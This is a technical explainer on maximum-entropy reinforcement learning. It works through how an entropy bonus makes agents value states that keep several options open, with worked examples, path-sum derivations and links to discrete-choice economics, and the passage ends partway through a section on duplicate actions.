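# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and the value of keeping options open

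## Values, policies and the entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by acting and collecting numerical rewards. In the standard form of the problem, the agent seeks only the largest total reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for the randomness of the agent's choices. Researchers use the method mainly to train robots and simulated bodies, where it tends to make learning faster and steadier. As a side effect, the agent places a higher value on a situation that leaves several good courses of action open than on one that leaves only one, even when both lead to the same reward.

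### States, returns and plain values

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, sets out the usual vocabulary. A state describes the agent's current situation. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a next state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; its symbol is π. The return is the sum of the rewards from a state onward, with later rewards counting for less:

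return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and when γ is near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

A small decision tree makes this concrete. A robot stands at a fork.

- If it goes left, it collects 0.1 at once and enters a corridor with one door. Behind the door is a reward of 1, and the run ends.
- If it goes right, it collects nothing at once and enters a hall with two doors. Behind each door is a reward of 1, and the run ends.

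With γ = 0.9, going left brings a return of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.0. Going right brings 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whichever door the robot takes.

The plain value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the example the corridor and the hall both have a plain value of 1, and the two action values at the fork are 1.0 for left and 0.9 for right. The arithmetic that produced them is the Bellman equation, by which the value of the present equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. For the best possible policy it reads:

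Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. The best policy goes left at the fork, so the fork has a plain value of 1.0.

Two features of this calculation matter later. First, a change in the value of a late state carries back to the states before it, multiplied by γ at each step. If the rewards behind the hall doors rose to 1.2, the action value of going right would rise to 1.08 and the best policy would change. Second, the value of a state is the maximum of its action values. Both doors in the hall are worth 1, so the second adds nothing to the hall's plain value, and removing it would change no other value in the tree.

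### The entropy bonus

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For a policy that takes action a with probability π(a|s), it is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

with the sum running over the actions. Natural logarithms give the answer in units called nats. A fair choice between two actions has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0.

The maximum-entropy objective adds this quantity to the reward at every step. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives it in the discounted form that is now common:

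J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The temperature α is the weight of the entropy bonus relative to the task reward. It can be read as the amount of reward that one nat of entropy is worth. The soft value of a state is the expected return plus the entropy bonuses from that state onward. Under the usual convention, which *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out, the soft action value includes the current reward and all future rewards and bonuses. It leaves out the bonus for the current choice, which enters only the soft state value, because an action value describes the situation after the agent has chosen.

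With α = 0.5, the robot can toss a fair coin between the doors in the hall. It collects 1 either way and earns an entropy bonus of 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35, so the hall has a soft value of 1.35. The corridor offers no choice and stays at 1. At the fork, going left still scores 1.0, but going right scores 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.21, so the order of the two actions has reversed although no reward has changed. The bonus from the coin toss outweighs the 0.1 advantage of going left only when the temperature is above about 0.16. Even at α = 0.5, the best policy goes right more often than left but not every time, because randomness at the fork also earns a bonus. When the actions differ in value, the soft value is a log-sum-exp of the soft action values, which is a smooth approximation of the maximum.

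The bonus changes the decision at the fork only because the objective counts entropy at future states. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) stresses the contrast with Boltzmann exploration, an older technique that randomises each choice according to the current action values. Boltzmann exploration raises entropy at the present step but does not seek out states where entropy will be high later. A robot using it would choose randomly once it reached the hall, but would be no more likely to go there because of that choice.

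The size of the effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but changes it when there is an entropy bonus. The robot's break-even temperature rises from 0.16 to 1.6, so the left turn is again better at α = 0.5. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes a trade-off between the magnitude of the reward and the entropy, with the ordinary problem returning in the limit of infinitely large rewards. Lowering α to zero has the same effect. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the rewards are.

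### Where the bonus came from

The idea started in the study of human behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) sets out to infer what taxi drivers care about from GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving around Pittsburgh. Many distributions over routes fit such data equally well, and the paper picks the one with the highest entropy, which shows no preference beyond those the data require. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extends the principle to settings where the agent learns the outcome of each action only after taking it. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops it at length. Soft Q-learning (Haarnoja and colleagues, 2017) takes the reward as given and uses neural networks to find the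 maximum-entropy policy. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes its algorithm's aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". This is one of several lines of research, and Levine finds the same framework in older work on control under names such as Kalman duality and KL-divergence control.

The preference for branching was visible from the beginning. Ziebart and colleagues describe three routes of equal reward from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road and split later. A rival model sets the probability of each turn at a junction by the value of the best route beyond that turn, so it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Its driver therefore takes the shared road two times in three at the first junction, only because that road divides later.

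On real trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route overlapped with 78.8% of the distance drivers covered, compared with 77.3% for its rival. The difference passed the paper's significance test, but it is small and is between the fits of two whole models, so it is weak evidence that drivers like roads that branch.

### Why researchers add it

One reason for the entropy bonus is exploration. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never find a better one, particularly when the better route begins with a penalty. The traditional remedy is to take random actions a small fraction of the time and reduce that fraction during training. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) calls this a heuristic and presents the entropy term as more principled because the randomness comes from the objective itself. In practice, the advantage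 is that the randomness is selective. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a longer paper on the same algorithm, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues note that the policy explores widely while giving up on clearly unpromising avenues, and that it divides its probability evenly among actions that look equally good. They also report considerably faster learning than with methods that maximize reward alone.

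An entropy bonus does not distinguish between a state the agent knows thoroughly and one it has barely seen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) criticizes this exploration as undirected, because it spreads probability without aiming at what is uncertain. The survey finds the practical benefits of the wider maximum-entropy framework clearest in robotics and other tasks with continuous actions.

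Another reason is robustness. Haarnoja and colleagues argue in the soft Q-learning paper that an agent that has learned several ways of doing a task can fall back on another when one fails. Suppose somebody jams one of the hall doors after training. A robot that tosses a coin still gets through half the time on its first try, whereas a robot that has settled on the jammed door does not get through at all. Ziebart and colleagues proved a related formal result in 2010. Among the distributions that their constraints allow, the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by logarithmic loss. This result is a guarantee for someone predicting an agent's behaviour, and does not by itself guarantee the agent a good return when the environment changes.

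The remaining reason is mathematical convenience. With plain rewards, any division of probability between the two hall doors is optimal, so the problem has no single answer. The negative of Shannon entropy is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere and has only one lowest point. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) lists it as a common choice among penalties of this type, and *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that such a penalty makes the optimal values and the optimal policy unique. In the hall, the only optimal policy is then to choose each door with equal probability.

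### Two reasons to value open options

None of these arguments treats open options as a goal. The robustness argument comes closest, but even there the extra options matter because the agent may later need one of them to complete the task. That kind of value is different from the value the entropy bonus creates.

Call a sequence of actions and states that can follow a given state a continuation. The option value of a state is the part of its value that comes from having several continuations to choose among. (The word has nothing to do here with the "options" of hierarchical reinforcement learning, which are reusable sub-policies.)

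Plain values already include instrumental option value. Suppose a prize of 2 lies behind one of the hall's two doors, chosen at random, with nothing behind the other, and the robot sees where the prize is as it walks in. The corridor's only door hides the same prize half the time. The hall now has a plain value of 2 and the corridor a plain value of 1, without any entropy bonus. If one hall door were bricked up, the hall's value would also drop to 1, so the second door is worth 1 unit of reward. If the robot could not see where the prize was, the second door would be worth nothing, because a blind choice between two doors does no better than one door. Instrumental option value depends on the agent knowing more at the moment of choice than it knew beforehand, or on its tasks varying. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies varying tasks, with agents that maximise ordinary return.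 It proves that, in environments with a suitable structure, actions that keep options open tend to be optimal across a wide range of reward functions.

An entropy bonus rewards options directly, and this built-in option value follows a different pattern because it is largest where the choice matters least. In the original hall, where both doors hold the same reward, the second door adds 0.35 to the robot's value at α = 0.5, although the choice makes no difference to the task. In the hall with the visible prize, the bonus adds only about 0.01 to the plain value, because a robot that reliably collects the prize has almost no room to act at random. An agent may keep its options open because they help with the task or because of the bonus, and its behaviour alone may not show which.

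The difference matters once the bonus is removed. Instrumental option value is part of the plain value, so it does not depend on α. The value that the bonus itself places on open options shrinks to zero as α approaches zero, provided that the agent recomputes its values. Most trained agents instead rely on cached values, which are estimates of long-run value computed in advance and stored so that the agent can act without working through the future again. These estimates do not update automatically when a distant reward changes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this limitation to explain inflexible habits in animals and people.

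A network trained at α = 0.5 could thus keep assigning 1.35 to the hall after the entropy bonus is removed, and its robot would keep turning right, losing 0.1 in reward each time. Whether real agents behave like this depends on how large the bonus is relative to competing rewards, and on whether the preference it creates persists once the bonus is gone.

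## How the entropy bonus turns a maximum into a sum over continuations

In the hall with two equally good doors, a fair coin toss maximizes entropy without losing any reward. In most choices, though, acting more randomly means losing some reward. If one door hides 1.0 and the other 0.8, each visit to the worse door loses 0.2, and the agent must work out how much randomness is worth that loss. This trade-off has one exact solution, and the extra value of open options follows from it.

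### The best policy at a single state

Take a state with n actions and suppose that the agent already knows their soft action values Q(a). It chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π) = Σ π(a) [ Q(a) − α log π(a) ]

Now give each action a weight, w(a) = exp(Q(a)/α), and let Z be the sum of the weights. Since Q(a) = α log w(a), the objective becomes

α log Z − α Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / (w(a)/Z) ]

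The fractions w(a)/Z are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The remaining sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and that distribution. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The term α log Z does not depend on π at all, so the agent can do no better than to bring the divergence to zero by setting π(a) equal to w(a)/Z. That leaves

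π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α)

V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

The first line is the Boltzmann policy, also called the softmax or Gibbs policy. The second is the log-sum-exp. Levine derives both through the KL divergence, starting at the last time step and working backward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formulas from the Gibbs variational principle, the name for this identity in statistical physics.

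At a temperature of 0.5, the agent chooses the door worth 1.0 with 60% probability and the door worth 0.8 with 40% probability, and the soft value is 1.26. Its expected reward is 0.08 lower than if it always chose the better door, but it receives an entropy bonus of 0.34. By the same formula, the robot at the fork in the earlier example goes right about 60% of the time.

Rearranging the policy formula gives an identity that holds for every action at once:

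V = Q(a) − α log π(a)

A poor action has a low Q but also a low probability, and the two differences cancel exactly. Applied to the best action, the identity shows that the soft value exceeds the largest Q by α log(1/π), where π is the probability of that best action. This probability cannot be above 1, and it cannot be below 1/n, since no other action is more likely. Therefore

max Q ≤ V ≤ max Q + α log n

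*Anderson Acceleration for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) derives these bounds more directly, using the fact that the entropy of a choice among n actions lies between 0 and log n. The upper bound is exact when all the action values are equal, as *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. V approaches the lower bound as α approaches zero. At very high temperatures, V approaches the average of the action values plus α log n, so the number of actions affects V more than their values do.

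The bounds apply to a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, Haarnoja and colleagues replace the sum with an integral. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, so the soft value can fall below the best action value. If the possible torques span an interval of width 0.1 and are all equally good, the bonus is α log 0.1, or about −2.3α. Measuring torque in units a tenth as large would make the bonus zero.

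### What one more action is worth

Suppose a state has soft value V, and somebody adds a new action with value Q. The sum inside the logarithm grows by one term:

exp(V′/α) = exp(V/α) + exp(Q/α)

Let p be the probability that the new action receives under the new best policy, which is exp((Q − V′)/α). Dividing the equation by exp(V′/α) gives 1 = exp((V − V′)/α) + p, and so

V′ − V = −α log(1 − p)

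The value of an option thus depends only on the temperature and how often the agent would use it. The table below shows the result at α = 0.1 for a state that starts with one action worth 1.0.

| Value of the new action | Probability it receives | Rise in soft value | Rise in plain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 0.213 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.069 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.031 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4.7% | 0.005 | 0 |
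| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.0007 | 0 |

Adding an action that is better than the existing one raises the soft value mostly because it raises the plain value. Adding an equally good action raises the soft value by 0.069 and leaves the plain value unchanged. If the added action is worse, the gain shrinks quickly as the shortfall in value grows, because the formula is close to αp for small p, and p decreases exponentially with the shortfall.

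Equally good actions also bring diminishing returns. The second adds 0.69α, the third 0.41α and the tenth 0.11α. The total for n such actions, α log n, grows without limit, but very slowly.

Removing an action lowers the value by as much as adding it would raise it. The formula also explains why the bonus is tiny in the hall with the visible prize, where the robot chooses the empty door only 1.8% of the time at α = 0.5.

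### When four good continuations beat one better one

Let state A have one continuation worth 1.0 and state B have four worth 0.9 each. An agent that maximises reward alone prefers A. With an entropy bonus the soft values are

V(A) = 1.0

V(B) = 0.9 + α log 4 = 0.9 + 1.386α

B is worth more than A when α log 4 exceeds 0.1, which means α is above 0.072. At α = 0.1, B is worth 1.039. At α = 0.05, B is worth 0.969, which is less than A.

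B needs more than exp(Δ/α) continuations to make up a shortfall of Δ, so the number required rises exponentially as the temperature α falls. When Δ = 0.1, B needs three continuations at α = 0.1, eight at α = 0.05, 149 at α = 0.02, and more than 22,000 at α = 0.01. The preference for options persists at low temperatures, but it matters only in near-ties unless the options are extremely numerous.

If an agent one step earlier can choose either A or B, and that step adds no reward or discount, it goes to B 60% of the time at α = 0.1. It still follows A's single continuation more often than any other, at 40%, while each of B's four gets 15%. The agent visits B more often only because those four smaller probabilities add up. An agent can therefore usually enter the state with more options even when its most frequent complete course of action is the one with the highest reward.

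### From single actions to whole paths

So far each continuation has been a single action with a fixed value. In a longer problem, the value of an action contains the soft value of the next state, which is itself a log-sum-exp. These nested formulas collapse into one when the environment is a finite tree, the transitions are deterministic and there is no discount. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) writes the soft Bellman equations for deterministic, undiscounted problems as

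Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Substituting the first equation into the second and removing the logarithm gives

exp(V(s)/α) = Σ exp(r(s, a)/α) · exp(V(s′)/α)

The right-hand side contains only products and sums. Substituting the same expression for exp(V(s′)/α), and then for the state after that, multiplies the reward factors along every branch until the branch ends, where V is zero. The product along a complete path is exp(return/α), so

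V(s) = α log Σ exp(return of path/α)

where the sum runs over all the paths that lead out of s. The maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation keeps the best path and discards the rest. Here every path contributes, with a weight that falls exponentially as its return drops below the best.

At each step, the best policy takes an action with probability exp((r + V(s′) − V(s))/α). Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels the intermediate values, so the whole path has probability exp((return − V(s))/α). Paths from the same state with equal returns are therefore equally likely, wherever they branch. This is why the three equal routes in Ziebart and colleagues' driving example each received a probability of one third.

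It also means that the timing of choices doesn't affect the soft value in this setting. A state that splits into four equal paths in one step has the same soft value as one that splits into two paths that each split in two. Steps without a choice add no bonus, and a proof in *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) contracts those that also carry no reward.

The sum counts paths, however, and several paths may lead to the same place. This causes a bias when maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is applied to the task of generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build objects such as molecules step by step and aim to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. With the logarithm of the reward as the return and α = 1, each path has a weight equal to the reward of the object at its end. An object that the agent can assemble in six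 orders then comes up six times as often as one with the same reward and only one order. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) credits the original GFlowNet work by Bengio and colleagues with identifying this bias, which makes the probability of an end state proportional to its reward times the number of paths that reach it. Dividing each object's reward by its number of paths corrects the bias. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) describes a correction that learns this number by solving another maximum-entropy problem, with the steps running in reverse.

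### Discounting and chance

Most practical algorithms discount future rewards, and then the collapse into a single sum fails. With a discount factor γ, the equation for one step becomes

exp(V(s)/α) = Σ exp(r(s, a)/α) · [exp(V(s′)/α)]^γ

The bracket contains a sum over later paths, and raising that sum to a power is not the same as summing the powers of its terms, so complete paths no longer have exact individual weights. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) bounds the soft value between two path formulas in a related problem, where the reward arrives only at the end and an average over paths from a fixed distribution replaces the sum. The lower bound discounts the final reward before averaging the exponentials, while the upper bound averages first and discounts the result. The bounds are equal when γ = 1.

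The change makes nearby choices worth more than distant ones. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and no reward on any path, an immediate four-way split adds 0.69 to the value, whereas a two-way split followed one step later by another adds 0.66. A single two-way choice adds 0.35 if it comes now and 0.12 if it comes ten steps later.

Chance transitions change the calculation in a different way. The soft action value then contains an average over next states:

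Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The expectation is outside the logarithm, so a branch that chance selects earns no entropy bonus. Suppose the robot from the earlier example meets a turnstile that opens one of two doors at random, each with a reward of 1 behind it. At α = 0.5 the turnstile is worth 1, while the hall, where the robot chooses between the doors at random itself, is worth 1.35, even though each door opens equally often in both cases. Choices that become available after a chance event still add to the value, weighted by the probability of reaching them. A turnstile that leads to the hall half the time and to the single-door corridor half the time is worth 1.17 before any discount.

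The expectation over chance outcomes belongs outside the logarithm. Putting it inside, as α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)], treats chance outcomes like the agent's own choices and makes the agent risk-seeking. At α = 0.5, a gamble that pays 2 or nothing with equal chances would be worth 1.66, although it pays 1 on average, so the agent would turn down a certain 1.5 to take it. Levine shows that this formula results from translating control directly into probabilistic inference, which infers what the agent would probably have done given that everything turned out well. He traces the error to an assumption that the agent can influence chance events in its own favour. Holding the transition probabilities fixed during the optimisation moves the expectation back outside.

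This framework also accommodates discounting. Levine notes that a discount factor of γ is equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ, at every step and whatever the agent does, of moving to a final state with no reward. The agent then earns entropy bonuses for the choices it may make if the run continues, but not for the uncertainty about whether the run will continue.

### How small bonuses accumulate

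At α = 0.2, a choice between two equally good actions is worth 0.139. That looks small next to a reward of 1, but an agent that meets such a choice at every step collects the bonus again each time. With γ = 0.99 the total is

0.2 × log 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 13.9

*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) shows that with n actions, discounted entropy over an endless run cannot exceed log n / (1 − γ). The paper uses this bound to show that a temperature α of at most (1 − γ)ε / log n is enough to keep the regularised value within ε of the unregularised one. For two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this gives a maximum of about 0.0014, less than a hundredth of 0.2.

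Whether 13.9 is large depends on the task. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100 without the bonus, so the bonus raises the total by about 14%. But if the only reward is a single 1 for reaching a goal that ends the run, choosing at random between two harmless actions forever is worth 13.9 and finishing is worth 1, so the best policy almost never finishes.

However, the bonus affects an agent's decisions only if it differs between the places the agent could go, because a bonus that is the same in every state raises all the alternatives equally. If one irreversible action leads to a region with three equally good actions at every step and another leads to a region with two, the soft values of the regions differ by 0.2 × log(3/2) / 0.01, or about 8.1. The agent would give up a one-off reward of 8 to enter the region with the extra action.

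Without discounting, the sum may be infinite. An environment with loops has infinitely many paths, and *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* notes that the regularised value function may then not be well defined. Suppose a state has one exit with reward 0 and two actions that each have reward −c and lead straight back to the same state. Each additional trip around the loop multiplies the number of paths by 2 and the weight of each path by exp(−c/α), so the sum converges only if c is greater than α log 2. This threshold equals the entropy bonus for one choice between two equally likely actions, and is about 0.139 at α = 0.2. If c is below it, each loop adds more in entropy bonus than it subtracts in reward.

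### When there is no reward

Setting all rewards to zero isolates the effect of the bonus. Every path then has weight 1, and in a deterministic, undiscounted problem with T steps left,

V(s) = α log(number of paths of length T that start at s)

The temperature now only scales the values. It cancels out of the policy, under which the agent moves to each neighbouring state with probability proportional to the number of paths that continue from there.

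Suppose three rooms are all connected to each other, and one of them also opens onto a closet. The agent must move at every step. With ten moves left, 2,353 paths start from each of the two rooms without a closet door, and 1,275 start from the closet. As the number of moves T grows, the factor by which each extra move multiplies these counts approaches about 2.17, and the closet's count approaches about 0.54 times that of either room without a closet door.

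Both numbers come from the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two places are connected and a 0 elsewhere. Raising this matrix to the power T counts the paths of length T. For large T, one growth factor dominates, the matrix's largest eigenvalue λ, and the relative number of paths from each place forms the matching eigenvector ψ. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, here by λ. For a connected network in which the counts settle down like this,

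V(s) ≈ α T log λ + α log ψ(s) + a constant

The term that grows with T is the same for all the rooms, so their values differ only through α log ψ(s), which does not grow with T. At α = 0.2, the closet is worth 0.12 less than a room without a closet door. An agent in the closet can leave after one step, so it gives up only a little future freedom. The differences in the previous example were large because the agent could not leave the region it had entered.

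*Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) studied this policy as a problem in physics. The walker moves from i to a neighbouring place j with probability ψ(j) / (λψ(i)), which is the Boltzmann policy for the values above. This makes all paths with the same length and endpoints equally likely. In the room with the closet door, an ordinary random walker picks each of the three exits a third of the time, while the maximal-entropy walker enters the closet only 21% of the time. Its choice at that junction is less random, but it gains more random choices later, so it averages 0.775 nats per step, against 0.759 for the ordinary walker.

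The difference between the two walkers is much larger on bigger networks. Burda and colleagues took a 40-by-40 grid of points, joined its opposite edges, and removed between 0.1% and 10% of the links at random. In the long run, an ordinary walker visits a point with one missing link three-quarters as often as an intact one, wherever the other missing links are. Once enough links are missing, the maximal-entropy walker spends nearly all its time in the largest roughly circular area with no missing links. Burda and colleagues argue that on a large enough grid this happens however small the fraction of missing links. Two intact points with four neighbours each can therefore have very different soft values, because the value depends on the choices available many steps later.

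Such a walker is a poor explorer, since it avoids most of the grid. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) instead seek a policy that visits all combinations of states and actions as evenly as possible. Their method also uses eigenvectors, but it rewards the agent for going where it seldom goes and removes the influence of the ordinary entropy term by repeatedly replacing the reference policy.

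The eigenvector result extends to problems with rewards. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each entry of the transition matrix by exp(r/α), so that steps with higher rewards carry more weight. The largest eigenvalue of this "tilted" matrix gives the long-run soft value per step, and its left eigenvector gives the relative soft values of the available actions. The paper measures randomness against a reference policy, which changes the entropy bonus only by a constant when that policy is uniform and every state has the same number of actions.

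Because of the treatment of chance described above, their exact solution describes an agent that controls only its own actions when transitions are deterministic, but with chance transitions it also lets the agent alter the transition probabilities, subject to a penalty. Levine warns against this assumption. In simulations on deterministic grid mazes, soft values from the eigenvector matched those from step-by-step calculation once the runs were long enough. In a 9-by-9 maze, lowering the temperature moved the agent from behaviour governed mainly by entropy to the shortest path to the goal.

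## What kind of option value the soft value measures

The log-sum-exp also arises in a model with no entropy bonus. Suppose each available action comes with a random extra reward, and the agent sees all the extras before it chooses. If the extras follow one particular distribution, the expected value of the best action, including its extra, equals the soft value exactly. A soft agent therefore values a set of actions as if it were about to see a new random extra reward for each one before choosing. Economists used this model decades before it appeared in reinforcement learning, and they also found its main weakness.

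### The best of several noisy values

Let each action be worth Q(a) plus a shock ε(a), drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution with scale α and mean zero. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. A shock falls below x with probability

P(ε < x) = exp(−exp(−x/α − c)),

where c is Euler's constant, about 0.577, which brings the mean to zero. The best total falls below x only if every action's total does, so its probability is a product over the actions:

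P(best < x) = exp(−Σ exp(−(x − Q(a))/α − c)) = exp(−exp(−(x − V)/α − c)), with V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

The right-hand side is the same Gumbel distribution, moved so that its mean is V. Therefore

E[ max ( Q(a) + ε(a) ) ] = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

The probability that a given action comes out best is the Boltzmann probability, so the choices match as well as the values.

At α = 0.5, each of the two hall doors is worth 1 plus a shock with a standard deviation of about 0.64. The larger of the two shocks averages 0.35, which is the bonus for a fair coin toss. The corridor's single door has a shock too, but the agent has no other door to choose, so the average bonus is zero.

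The entropy bonus is the average shock of the action the agent chooses. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this average for a particular action as −α log π(a). For the doors worth 1.0 and 0.8, again at α = 0.5, the chosen door's shock averages 0.26 when the agent picks the better door and 0.46 when it picks the worse one. The second average is higher because only a large shock makes the worse door the best choice. Weighting the two averages by how often the agent picks each door gives 0.34, the same bonus as before.

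*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the two models agree exactly only if the shocks have mean zero. A standard Gumbel shock has a positive mean and would add 0.577α at every step. The corridor would then be worth 1.29 at α = 0.5, even though it offers no choice.

### Private tastes and preference for flexibility

Discrete-choice economics studies how people pick among alternatives, such as ways of getting to work. Daniel McFadden's 1973 logit model gives each alternative a Gumbel-distributed taste shock, and economists call the value of the resulting menu the logsum. John Rust extended the model to sequences of decisions in 1987, in a study of when a bus company replaced its engines. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that Rust's model reduces to McFadden's when the discount factor is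 zero.

Economists needed the shocks to explain their data. In an ordinary decision problem, the best policy usually prescribes one action per state, so everyone in the same situation should do the same thing, but people don't. Rust's model attributes the variation to shocks, which are parts of the reward that the decision maker sees and the economist does not. The choices therefore look random to the economist, even though the decision maker never randomises.

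The bonus therefore means different things in the two fields. Rawat and Rust split an action's value into one part from observed rewards and another from the shocks. For the right turn at the fork, with α = 0.5, the parts are 0.9 and 0.31. In the economic model, a person who turns right enjoys both. A robot trained with an entropy bonus has no private tastes to satisfy, so neither it nor its owner receives the 0.31. We can't tell which model is true from a record of states and actions, since both predict the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust find it unclear, from an economist's standpoint, why anyone should care about the entropy of a policy for its own sake.

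The Gumbel distribution is also used for convenience. Normally distributed shocks would be at least as natural, but they give no simple formula. The exact size of the bonus, α log n for n equal actions, therefore depends on a mathematically convenient assumption, and no evidence about tastes supports it.

A more general theory doesn't depend on this shortcut. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. Someone who knows that they will want the fish gains nothing from a menu that also offers meat. Kreps considered preferences in which a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and in which two menus combined can be strictly better than either alone. He showed that, under suitable conditions, such a person chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a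 menu then has the form

value of menu = Σ over possible tastes k of [ max over items a of U(a, k) ],

where U(a, k) is the utility of item a under taste k, already weighted by the importance of that taste.

The log-sum-exp belongs to this family, with a continuous range of tastes in place of the sum. It is an extreme member because every added action raises the value. Gumbel shocks have no upper limit, so even a poor action is occasionally the best. In Kreps's general form, by contrast, an item that isn't the best under any possible taste adds nothing to the menu's value. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, broadened the family in the other direction by allowing a person to prefer commitment, meaning fewer options, in some circumstances.

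### When the uncertainty is real

The instrumental option value in plain values has the same general form, but the uncertainty comes from the world, as with the prize hidden behind one of the hall's doors. Suppose a delivery robot can take the road, which always brings a reward of 1, or the ferry, which brings 1.6 on the half of days when it runs and 0 otherwise. If somebody fixes the route in advance, the road is worth 1 and the ferry 0.8. If the robot learns whether the ferry is running before it chooses, it takes the ferry on good days and the road on bad ones:

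0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3

The menu is worth 0.3 more than the better of its two actions, without any entropy bonus.

Now take a robot that cannot find out about the ferry but has an entropy bonus at α = 0.56. Its two action values are 1 and 0.8, and the log-sum-exp gives the menu a soft value of 1.30. This matches the informed robot's average return of 1.3 per day, but the robot with the entropy bonus collects only 0.92 on average because it takes the ferry on 41% of days. It would collect more by always taking the road.

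The two kinds of value also respond differently to a new option. In the table, the new option is a second ferry that, like the first, brings 1.6 on half of all days.

| Second ferry | Plain value with information | Soft value without information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| Runs on the same days as the first | 1.3 | 1.49 |
| Runs on the days when the first doesn't | 1.6 | 1.49 |

A ferry that runs on the same days is useless to the informed robot, while one that fills the gaps is worth another 0.3. The soft value rises by 0.19 in both cases. It depends only on the average value of each action, because the imaginary shocks are independent by assumption. A real option is useful when it succeeds when the others fail, which the log-sum-exp does not take into account.

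The soft value also differs from real option value in how it treats timing. Real option value usually favors deciding late, because information tends to arrive over time. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, prove that an agent with the standard discounted logit values prefers to decide early, even if the consequences come at the same later date. Suppose two prizes of 1 will arrive in ten steps, and the agent can choose between them now or when they arrive. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, choosing now is worth 0.9¹⁰ + 0.35 = 0.70. Waiting is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 1.35 = 0.47, because the discount also shrinks the 0.35 bonus. Fudenberg and Strzalecki trace this result to the assumption that shocks attach to every action, including actions with no immediate consequence. If the shocks attached only to outcomes, the agent would never prefer an earlier choice to a later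 one.

### Duplicate actions

The main objection to the logit model concerns a commuter who likes driving and the red bus equally, and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about the colour, so they should still drive half the time. But the logit model now has three alternatives and assigns each a probability of one third, which puts the commuter on a bus two days in three. The repainting also raises the model's value for the menu by 0.41α.

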